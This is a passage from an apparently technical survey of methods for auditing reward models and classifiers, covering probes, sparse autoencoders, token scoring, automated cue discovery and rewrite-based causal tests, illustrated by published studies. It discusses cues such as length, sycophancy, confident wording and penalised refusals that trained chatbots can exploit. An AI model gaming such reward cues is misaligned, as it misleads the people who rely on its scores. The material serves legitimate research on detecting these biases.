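In this invented example, the score has 0.07 bits of excess information about the hospital, and the activations contain another 0.50 bits that are not in the score. A linear probe could underestimate both figures if the relation between activations and hospital differs by diagnosis. Training a separate probe for each diagnosis avoids this problem.

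### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, probed classifiers trained on simple tasks for attributes that had little to do with those tasks. They call the result overlearning. These are their results for the last layer before the output:

| What the classifier predicts | Side attribute | Guessing | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
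| Gender from a face (another dataset) | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Exact type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Age from a tweet | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Rating from a review | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% |

Gender was almost unrelated to race or identity in these datasets. A perfect gender score would therefore reveal almost nothing about race, and nearly all the information the probe found was excess.

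Keeping an attribute constant in the training data didn't stop a probe from recovering it. When Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of only one race, a probe could still tell four races apart with 61% to 62% accuracy. The classifiers had no contrast between races to learn from, so general features of faces were probably enough for the probe.

The accuracies in the table don't show how well a probe would do on an untrained network. The closest test reused the classifiers' early layers to train new models on small datasets. With 4% of the original amount of data, a model built on the gender classifier identified people 15.1 points more accurately than a model trained from scratch, so training on gender had produced features that helped with identity. The benefit was usually smaller on other tasks, and close to zero or slightly negative for predicting patients' ages from medical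 records.

Song and Shmatikov suggest that varied data lead a network to learn general features. They found that, with the same number of training images, a classifier trained on 50 people's faces stayed closer to its random starting point than one trained on 500 people's. They also tried to erase the side attributes, with limited success.

### Race and diet in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks that predicted patients' self-reported race with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. These results held up on images from other hospitals. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray.

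Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether known differences between groups could explain the results. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing bone density information made little difference. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole, and they still beat chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. The researchers could not find any feature of the images that explained the results.

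They trained these networks to predict race, so the main results show that X-rays contain information about race, but don't establish that a pneumonia scorer's activations do. The preprint, *Reading Race* (2021), reports that the findings also hold for models optimised for clinical tasks. An earlier study that Gichoya and colleagues discuss is closer to a probe of activations, because it retrained only the last layers of networks already trained on other X-rays. Those networks predicted sensitive attributes with an AUC of just 0.66 on X-rays from 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that mismatched labels lowered the AUC, but race may also be harder to predict from another network's features than from the image.

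Known confounders do seem to explain predictions of race from another kind of scan, ultrasound videos of the heart. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex accurately from these videos, but race less accurately. The race predictions also carried over poorly to other institutions and seemed to depend on confounders that differ between racial groups. An auditor should therefore repeat the confounder checks for each type of image.

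Confounders can make an attribute predictable even when it has no plausible link to the input. In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a summary from the researchers' own institution, describes the accuracy as surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls it moderate. The networks relied on confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and between clinical sites.

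Suppose two clinics each take half of the X-rays, and 70% of patients at one clinic and 30% at the other avoid refried beans. A network that recognises the clinic can predict the diet correctly 70% of the time. Conditional probing with the clinic as the baseline would show that the image adds no information about diet beyond what the clinic already gives. One baseline may not be enough, however. Dartmouth Health reports that the networks could also predict the year of the X-ray, and that when the researchers blocked one shortcut, the networks learned another.

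### Chess concepts in a value function

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, so human concepts could not have come from its training data. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for such concepts in the network's activations. They took concepts from the evaluation formulas of conventional chess programs, ranging from simple ones, such as a pawn with no enemy pawns in its way, to an assessment of the whole position. They then trained sparse linear probes, which use only a few activations, on every block of the network at many points in its training.

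The baseline was a probe on the network's input, the encoded board. Probes read many concepts more accurately from the activations than from the board, so the network had made that information easier to extract. Many concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, and a second training run followed much the same pattern. The activations only partly matched human concepts, and the positions where the probes made large errors had features in common.

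McGrath and colleagues also predicted the value function's output from sets of human concepts. This is a useful way to audit any scorer, because the weights show which named attributes track the score. Early in training, material (the pieces each side has left) was the main predictor. King safety and mobility became important only later, so an audit of an early version would have been out of date for the finished one.

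### Feedback signals in language models

Probes can also test what a language model has learned from feedback. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained small language models to write positive film reviews, using a reward based on a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. They then tested whether probes could recover those ratings from the models' activations.

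They chose the five layers that had changed most in training and rewrote their activations with sparse autoencoders. They built sets of three texts, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". For each set, they measured how far the activations for the positive and negative words were from those for the neutral word. They trained a linear probe to predict this distance, with a plus sign for positive words and a minus sign for negative ones, then compared the probe's predictions with the human ratings.

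The best model's predictions had a Kendall correlation of 0.093 with the ratings, so its probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The other two models had correlations of 0.042 and 0.023, which could easily be chance. The probes were much better at telling positive words from negative ones, putting 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative words on the correct side. But one probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, when its true rating was 2.7.

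In two further experiments, Marks and colleagues trained models to prefer either helpful and harmless replies or toxic ones. Probes separated positive from negative examples with at least 99.8% accuracy. However, toxic and harmless texts are easy to tell apart, and probes might do as well on a language model that had received no feedback. The study's only baseline for the word ratings was a probe with random weights, which does not rule this out. Running the same probes on the models before feedback training would have been a better control.

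Marks and colleagues also had GPT-4 pick out features that seemed related to the sentiment task, then removed them. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, so the features seem to contribute to the reward in those two. It stayed at 1.43 in the third model.

Language models' activations also contain information about whether their own answers are right. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) averages a model's activations over each solution to a maths problem, reduces them to 50 numbers, and uses a linear rule to classify the solution as correct or incorrect. The rule was about 80% accurate at every layer. Some of that accuracy could come from detecting which problems are easy. An auditor could check this by comparing the rule's outputs for correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem.

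### Probing reward models

Much less work looks inside reward models themselves. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes such research as almost non-existent and offers a set of tools for it. They build on the fact that a reward model's last step is linear:

r = w·h + b,

where h is the final activation vector, w holds the weights of the reward head and b is a constant. To find a direction for an attribute such as confidence or wordiness, the tools compare activations for texts that differ in that attribute. They then measure how closely this direction lines up with w. If an attribute lines up well and is known to be easy to exploit, the tools flag it as a risk.

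Nadaf also applied w to earlier layers to see when a model's preference between two replies appears. In Skywork, a popular reward model, half of the final gap between the replies' scores appeared only about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, another reward model, half of the gap appeared between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the kind of question. An auditor who looks for the preference only in the middle layers could miss most of it.

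It is difficult to find a direction that tracks only one attribute because preferred replies often differ from rejected ones in several ways at once. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains an autoencoder on the difference between the two replies' activations, with separate coordinates for length, sycophancy and confidence. For length, it uses natural differences between replies, along with rewrites that lengthen or shorten them. Rewriting can leave its own traces, so an extra term in the training loss captures changes that all the rewrites share. Without something like this, a probe for confidence might instead detect that an AI had edited the reply.

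### What probes miss

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. McGrath and colleagues took their list of concepts from human chess theory, so their probes could not have revealed a concept that people had never named. A follow-up study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), found that AlphaZero's games had features absent from human games, and that four top grandmasters could learn some of its unfamiliar concepts from examples.

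A probe can also miss an attribute it was trained to find. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 at random, and the attribute is whether they match. A linear probe will do no better than guessing, although multiplying the two numbers gives the answer every time. The information could also be in a layer that nobody probed.

A successful probe shows that the scorer's activations contain the information, but not that the information affects the score. Suppose a reward head has weights w = (2, −1), and making a reply longer moves its final activations in the direction (1, 2). A reply at (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and a longer version at (2.5, 2.5) also scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A length probe with weights (1, 2) gives 2.5 for the short reply and 7.5 for the long one, so length is easy to read from the activations even though it has no effect on the score. This reasoning applies only to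 the last layer, because later layers can process anything present in an earlier one.

Some researchers therefore use probes to choose what to test next. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trains probes throughout a language model to find where sycophancy can be read from the activations, then shifts the activations along the probes' directions to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

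Nadaf's results show why the second step is necessary even in a reward model with a linear head. The formula for r splits the score exactly into contributions from each of the network's components. Nadaf ranked the components once by these contributions and again by how much the score changed when a component's activations from one reply replaced those from another. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.027 for ArmoRM and −0.256 for Skywork, so in Skywork, components with larger contributions tended, if anything, to have smaller effects.

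## Finding correlates nobody listed

Probes and measures of excess information work only on attributes someone has already named. An auditor who checks a helpfulness score for length, flattery and confidence won't learn that it also falls whenever a reply contains a web address. To find such cues without a list, an auditor can break preference data into features and see which ones predict people's choices, score every possible one-word answer, or have a language model propose cues and then test them. Each approach produces many candidates, and some will be flukes.

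### Decomposing preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders to describe what people rewarded in seven preference datasets. Each example has a prompt, two replies, and a label recording which reply someone chose.

They first ran every reply through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other represents how the two replies differ:

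e_Δ = e_A − e_B.

For each dataset, they trained an autoencoder with 32 features on these differences. About four features were active for a typical pair. One pair might differ in emojis, formality, confidence and topic. Larger autoencoders produced more repetitive features and predicted people's choices hardly any better.

This step ignores the labels, so it shows which preferences a dataset could reveal. If the two replies in every pair are equally religious, for instance, the labels can't show whether people prefer religious replies. Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from one model, which was asked for four replies with diverse values, and they differed more in content,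 such as whether they mentioned the environment. A developer can check for such differences before paying anyone to label the data.

Next, Movva and colleagues named each feature by showing a language model five pairs with large values of that feature and asking what distinguished the replies. Another language model then read 300 held-out pairs and marked which reply had more of the named quality. They kept the name only if these marks correlated significantly with the feature's values.

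Finally, they fitted a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that people prefer A by e^β. With β = 0.4, an even chance becomes 60%. The length term stops a feature from getting credit just because longer replies have more of it. When the researchers left it out, features resembling length appeared among the preferences.

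The regression has no term for reply quality, so it also finds expected correlates. Across the datasets, people preferred direct, relevant replies, and a perfect helpfulness score would also be higher for such replies. The auditor still has to compare the features with the written statement of what the score should predict.

The features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained for the same task. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The rest comes from information the features don't capture, so the reward model could still rely on something unacceptable even if every listed feature is acceptable. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because text embeddings probably don't represent correctness.

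Some people in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a reply, which allowed an independent check. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

### What the datasets reward

These are some of the preferences that Movva and colleagues found, with length held constant:

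| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
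| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points | 10% |

Users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, disliked refusals more than anything else the autoencoder found. Movva and colleagues confirmed that many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. The preference affected a reward model they trained on the LMArena data, which got 8.9% of the safety questions right on RewardBench 2, a test set where guessing gets 25%. After they swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, a new reward model got 46.2% right and did about as well as the first on other questions.

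The same feature can help a reply in one dataset and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. LMArena's users strongly preferred an informal tone, which PRISM's participants disliked more than any other feature. Developers often combine such datasets, and a reward model trained on the combined data may learn something that none of the groups wanted.

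The result for sustainability shows why an auditor has to read the examples behind a feature. People in Community Alignment seemed to dislike replies about the environment, yet 75% of them described their politics as center or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so people were probably rejecting irrelevant material. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to give lower scores to replies about sustainability, even when the user asks about it.

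### Decomposing a reward model's activations

Preference data can't reveal values that a reward model inherited from its base model, so an auditor also needs to search the model itself. Riggs (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on part of HH-RLHF. Jannik Brinkmann had trained autoencoders on six of its layers, with 32,000 features per layer. Riggs took the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps in score and looked for features whose removal changed the score.

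Riggs used attribution patching, which estimates each feature's effect from the slope of the score, because removing every feature in turn would have taken too long. If a feature has a value of 3 and the score falls by 0.4 for each unit of it, removing the feature should raise the score by about 1.2. Riggs used these estimates to pick 300 features, then removed them one at a time to measure their real effects.

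One feature responded to the phrase "I don't know", and removing it raised one reply's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for repeated text or web addresses. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, although nobody had thanked the assistant. Telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake also raised the score.

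Removing the features rarely accounted for the whole effect. Replies with web addresses still scored poorly after Riggs removed the five features most relevant to them. The rest of the effect may come from features Riggs didn't find, or from parts of the activations the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

Readers questioned whether the autoencoder was necessary. One counted strings in the training data and found 940 pairs with "https://" only in the rejected reply and 199 with it only in the preferred reply. Another suggested reading high-scoring replies, guessing what they had in common and testing the guess with edits. Riggs replied that an edit can change more than the auditor intends. For example, shortening a reply might also remove its final full stop, and the auditor would see this in the features. Riggs described the reward model as poor, and a better one might not rely on such crude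 cues.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Because a reward model can score any text, an auditor can also give it every possible short answer. Language models read text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. This took about 256,000 scores for each model built on Gemma and 128,000 for each built on Llama.

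The researchers then sorted the tokens by score. One Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" near the top, along with "felicity" and "sonder". It gave its lowest scores to words such as "murderers" and "ransomware", but also to "blacks" and "pathologist". An auditor would be unlikely to include pathologists in a list of attributes to check.

The reward models in the study undervalued references to several groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people. Christian and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect of training models to be harmless, perhaps because words for these groups often appear in offensive text. The models also overvalued common tokens, so their scores correlate with word frequency too.

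The search covers every one-token answer, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 16 billion possible two-token answers, which is too many to search in full. The researchers used an optimization method to look for longer answers with very high or low scores and found similar patterns, although this method can miss the most extreme answers. The results may also depend on the prompt, and a reward model trained on whole replies may behave unusually when it scores a fragment of a word.

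### Tracing values to the base model

The rankings differed even between reward models from the same developer, and the choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in these differences. To find out how the rankings differed, Christian and colleagues tested the same ten models again in 2026, using word lists psychologists had already validated. One list contains words about agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and words about communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends").

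The four Gemma-based models showed a relative preference for communion words, and the six Llama-based models for agency words, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) between 0.40 and 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the values follow bell curves, a d of 0.4 means that a random draw from the higher group will be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

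The effect looks larger among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most when developers train a chatbot to get high scores. On average, the top ten tokens for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Half of the 54 prompts asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest, which helps to separate a value from a general bias towards certain words. A model that values love should rank "love" high as the greatest thing and low as the worst, while a model biased towards the word will rank it high both times. The differences in agency and communion reversed on the "worst" prompts, as expected. Differences in words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, from another list, didn't reverse, so they may reflect something other than the models' values.

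To trace the pattern's origin, Christian and colleagues looked at how likely the underlying language models were to answer with each word. They found the same contrast in Gemma and Llama both before and after chat training.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model. If one gives a token the probability p and the other gives it q, then log q − log p shows how strongly a reward would have to favor the token to turn the first model into the second. Rare tokens make this measure unreliable. A token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a million has a log ratio of 13.8, although neither model would ever use it. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average probability:

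½(p + q)(log q − log p).

The rare token now scores about 0.000007, while a token whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30 scores 0.22. For the prompt about the greatest thing ever, the token that most distinguished Llama from Gemma was "Freedom". "Love" ranked second from the opposite end, after a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

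More preference data reduced the inherited difference. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 preference pairs from one dataset and 77,000 from another. The amount of data mattered more than its source, and the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was small at about 100,000 pairs. During training, scores for agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model, while scores for communion words such as "families" rose in the Llama-based model.

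Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The team used a training method that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values. An auditor therefore can't assume that a large preference dataset has removed the base model's influence.

### Proposing cues and testing them

Language models can also suggest cues for an auditor to test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tried this on classifiers that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They showed a language model batches of training examples without the labels and asked it for surface patterns. Each suggestion had to include short code that returns true or false, so a computer could check the pattern on every example.

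The language model suggested 625 patterns. After removing duplicates and faulty code, the researchers tested the remaining 172 for association with each of the three labels. They split 5,000 examples into a discovery set and a validation set, and a pattern had to pass on both. They then merged overlapping patterns and kept the ten that scored best on a mix of strength, coverage and precision.

These ten included known problems with the dataset. For example, pairs of sentences that share many words are often labeled "follows", and pairs whose second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never" are often labeled "contradicts".

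A pattern in the data may not affect the classifier, so Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model edit examples to remove each pattern while keeping the correct answer the same. They confirmed an effect for nine of the ten patterns on BERT, an older language model, and for six on its successor RoBERTa. Removing one form of word overlap lowered the probability of "follows" by 15 percentage points on average. Three patterns that affected BERT had no detectable effect on RoBERTa, a difference that searching the data alone could not have found because both models had learned from the same data.

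The pattern with the strongest association, a word like "always" in the first sentence and a word like "never" in the second, failed the test on both models. Removing it lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing negation words, which passed. But the pattern occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm a real effect.

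Language models can suggest cues that simpler searches miss. In a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, a search for single words associated with the label found only insults. UNMASK's ten patterns included mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation, and together covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, missing the two that concerned men and women.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench 2 without testing any reward model. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals were strongly associated with one side of the preference (odds ratio 161). This may be expected, since refusing is often the right response to a harmful request. In other questions, the preference was associated with an answer's length, headings and opening words, and these correlates deserve more suspicion.

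*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes possible explanations for a reward model's scores instead of looking for patterns in its data. A language model reads two replies and suggests behaviors that might have earned one of them the higher score. Another language model then edits the replies to test each suggestion. If the suggestion is right, adding the behavior to the lower-scoring reply should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring reply should lower its score. The researchers then train the first model to prefer suggestions that passed both tests.

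The best version passed both tests 48% of the time on one reward model and 41% and 45% on two others. On the first model, GPT-4o without special training passed 36% of the time, and an older method that uses a fixed list of attributes passed 21%. Some of the successes may be luck, because an irrelevant edit that moved scores up or down at random would pass both tests about a quarter of the time.

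The failures are easy to overlook because the explanations sound right. Explanations from the best version correctly predicted which reply the reward model preferred in 92% of cases. An explanation can predict the preferred reply by describing any visible difference between a good reply and a bad one, whether or not the reward model uses it.

From 50 pairs of replies, He and colleagues found six possible biases in a reward model built on Mistral. These included padding, formal wording, repeating the user's details and adding exact confidence levels. One example changes "can" to "should" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy", making the sentence sound more decisive without adding information. Fifty pairs are enough to suggest these biases but too few to show how common they are.

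A language model's list of reasons can be incomplete. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked a model for reasons to choose each of two options, then condensed the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. These captured about 14% to 17% of the variation between the options' embeddings for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot replies. Much of the remaining variation may not matter to anyone's preferences, but an auditor who tests only these dimensions would leave most of the differences between replies unexamined. Autoencoders complement this approach because they start from the differences themselves.

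### Too many comparisons

Every such search tests many candidates, and some will pass by chance. UNMASK tested 172 patterns against each of three labels, for a total of 516 tests. If none of the patterns were related to the labels, about 26 tests would pass at the usual 5% significance level.

Movva and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction when they checked their feature names. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which makes even one false result unlikely but can reject many real ones. Ravuru and Srivastava used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false results, on average, below a chosen share of the results that pass. This suits a search better because the auditor will retest the cues that pass.

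Even after a correction for multiple comparisons, the largest estimated effects tend to be too large. If 32 features have no real effect on the win rate and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the largest estimate will typically be nearly 5 points away from zero. An auditor should therefore measure a feature's effect again on new data before reporting its size.

Christian and colleagues did something similar with the contrast between love and freedom, which they first noticed while reading the rankings of ten reward models. Testing more prompts on the same models showed that the contrast didn't depend on one question, but it could still have been peculiar to those models. For a more independent test, they trained new pairs of reward models from Gemma and Llama.

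### Selecting and testing on the same data

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how a search can seem to find something important when it has mostly found formatting. They took solutions that a language model had written during reinforcement learning and labelled 1,000 with high rewards as good reasoning and 1,000 with low rewards as bad reasoning. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama's activations for these texts.

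The researchers used the silhouette score to measure how well the features separated the two groups. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means the groups overlap. With all the features, the score was 0.005. The researchers then kept only the features that each separated the groups on their own and used them to draw a map of the solutions. The score on this map was 0.79.

The second figure is circular because the researchers measured the separation on the same solutions they had used to choose the features. Even if none of the 16,384 features were related to the reward, about 820 would differ between the groups by chance at the 5% significance level. To avoid this, an auditor can choose features on one set of solutions and measure the separation on another.

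Nagilla and colleagues checked their result against an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary text. On the same solutions, it gave a silhouette score of 0.012, and none of its features met the selection threshold. Using only its 50 most different features raised the score to just 0.02. The clear separation therefore depended on training the autoencoder on the selected solutions. The researchers didn't train one on similar solutions without selecting them by reward, so they can't say how much the selection contributed.

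The good solutions were also more complete. Nearly all (99%) put the final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones. All the good solutions closed the block of text set aside for reasoning, compared with 83% of the bad ones. The median length was 1,211 words for good solutions and 453 for bad ones.

A classifier given only the length, the box and the closed block separated good solutions from bad ones with an AUC of 0.70, a rough estimate with a margin of 0.20 either way. This partial-input baseline shows that an auditor could distinguish much of the "good reasoning" from the "bad" without looking at any reasoning. A classifier using counts of words and phrases reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out solutions.

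The autoencoder's features may still contain information about reasoning despite these results. An AUC and a silhouette score measure different things, so comparing them can't show how much the features add to the three cues. Conditional probing with the three cues as the baseline could measure this. An auditor could also compare only solutions that have a boxed answer and are similar in length.

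### Misleading names

A feature's name is a hypothesis linking the feature to a concept, and the evidence for it is often thin. Language models usually name a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly, which may not resemble the other examples that activate it. Nagilla and colleagues found a feature that responded to words such as "think", "formula" and "remember", which might suggest careful reasoning. It also responded to common function words, so they treated that interpretation as tentative.

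Checking the name on new examples helps, but a name can pass this check while describing little of the feature. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 tests, a correlation of about 0.18 is statistically significant but accounts for about 3% of the variation in the feature's values. The auditor should report the size of the correlation and read examples from the whole range of values, as Movva and colleagues recommend.

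An accurate name can also be too narrow. Riggs found features that responded to film titles and famous people, but adding these to prompts didn't change the score as expected. Riggs later suspected that the features actually responded to list items. The best test is to write new examples that fit only one of the possible explanations, such as a film title in an ordinary sentence or a list with no names in it.

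### When a search finds nothing

Ravuru and Srivastava tested 95 candidate patterns on the RewardBench 2 questions about following precise instructions, and none passed. They couldn't tell whether those questions had no surface cues or had cues their patterns couldn't express. Short pieces of code can count words and headings but can't easily detect a topic or tone.

An auditor can find out what a search tends to miss by planting a cue and looking for it. Christian and colleagues did this before relying on their weighted comparison of language models. They trained a copy of Gemma to favor ten words about authority, then tested how well several measures recovered those words. The weighted measure did best. An auditor of a reward model could train a copy to favor a particular phrase, tone or topic, then check whether the search finds it.

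## Testing whether a correlate moves the score

A search for correlates gives the auditor a list of attributes that the score predicts or that a probe can read from the scorer's activations. The scorer may encode some of these attributes without using them. To find out which ones it uses, the auditor has to change each one, either in the input or in the activations partway through the network, and see whether the score changes.

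### Changing the input

The simplest experiment uses pairs of inputs that differ in only one attribute. An auditor who suspects that a reward model favours confident language could write hedged and confident versions of each of 200 replies, then average the differences in score. Writing good pairs by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model to rewrite existing replies.

However, a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to change whether film reviews started with a vowel and to leave everything else alone, but it also corrected spelling mistakes. One badly misspelled review began with "It" and had a reward of −7.6. The rewritten version began with "Great", with no spelling mistakes, and had a reward of −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

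The solution is to rewrite the review again so that it starts with a vowel, as the original did. This third version also had a reward of −5.6. Neither rewrite has spelling mistakes, so comparing them isolates the first letter, which had no effect on the reward.

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, applies this idea to a whole dataset. Let w be 1 if reply y to prompt x has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite that adds the attribute, Re(y, 0) a rewrite that removes it, and R the reward. The estimated effect for each reply is

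δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if w = 1,

δ = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if w = 0.

The average of δ over all replies estimates how much adding the attribute would change the reward if everything else stayed the same.

The scores in this example are invented. The attribute is confident language, and only the two confident replies have spelling mistakes.

| Reply | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from RATE |
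|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (confident) | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| B (confident) | 2.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | −1.8 | +0.4 |
| C (hedged) | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.5 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| D (hedged) | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 | +0.5 | +0.6 |

The naive method compares the original confident replies with the original hedged ones and gives an effect of 2.7 − 4.2 = −1.5. Comparing each original with a single rewrite gives an average of −0.55. RATE gives +0.5, so this reward model scores confident replies higher, although the other two estimates are negative.

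Averaging A and B gives the effect on replies that were already confident (0.45), and averaging C and D gives the effect on replies that were hedged (0.55). Reber and colleagues found that these two averages can differ substantially in real reward models. The average for hedged replies is the relevant one for an auditor who worries that a chatbot will learn to add confidence.

The method gives an unbiased estimate if the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of everything else. The first condition fails if the rewriter invents facts when lengthening a reply but doesn't remove them when shortening it again. The second fails if spelling mistakes lower the reward more in a confident reply than in a hedged one.

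### How much the correction matters

Reber and colleagues compared the methods on a case with a known answer by adding spelling mistakes to reviews that started with a vowel. As they misspelled more of the words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while RATE stayed near zero. They also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. As they made length and positive sentiment more strongly correlated in the test data, the naive estimate changed a great deal, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, and RATE hardly moved.

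On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported "length bias" in reward models may come from naive evaluation. They also compared one reward model with a successor whose developers had tried to reduce length bias and other biases. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it had seemed, and the successor may have begun to penalise complexity.

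The paper shows these comparisons as charts and also lists the rewards for eight randomly chosen replies whose length GPT-4o changed. For these eight, greater length raises the score from a reward model called ArmoRM by an average of 0.019 when estimated with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Most of the apparent effect of length in this sample therefore came from other changes, though eight replies are far too few for a reliable estimate.

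An auditor still has to read some of the rewrites. GPT-4o sometimes answered replies phrased as questions instead of rewriting them. To make a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative, it asked whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". The wording of the instruction also determines what the experiment measures, since "more helpful" and "more helpful, with extra information" lead to different rewrites. Cost is a smaller problem, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

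### Testing whether a change disturbs comparisons

RATE estimates an average change in the score. But developers use reward models to compare replies, and a change in the text that barely affects the average score can still change the results of these comparisons. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for this.

They start with pairs of replies in which one is known to be better, and record the reward model's confidence M in the better one, which is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives it. They then alter the prompt or the replies, record the new confidence M′, and calculate the drop ΔM = M − M′ for each of the N pairs. The effect size e and the test statistic t are

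e = mean(ΔM) / sd(ΔM) and t = e√N.

If the alteration does no systematic harm, rises and drops in confidence should be equally likely. The test therefore flips the sign of each ΔM at random, recalculates t, and repeats this B times. If c of the repetitions give a t at least as large as the original, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). Suppose confidence drops by an average of 0.03 over 100 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then e is 0.3 and t is 3. If only 1 of 999 repetitions gives a t of at least 3, the p-value is 0.002.

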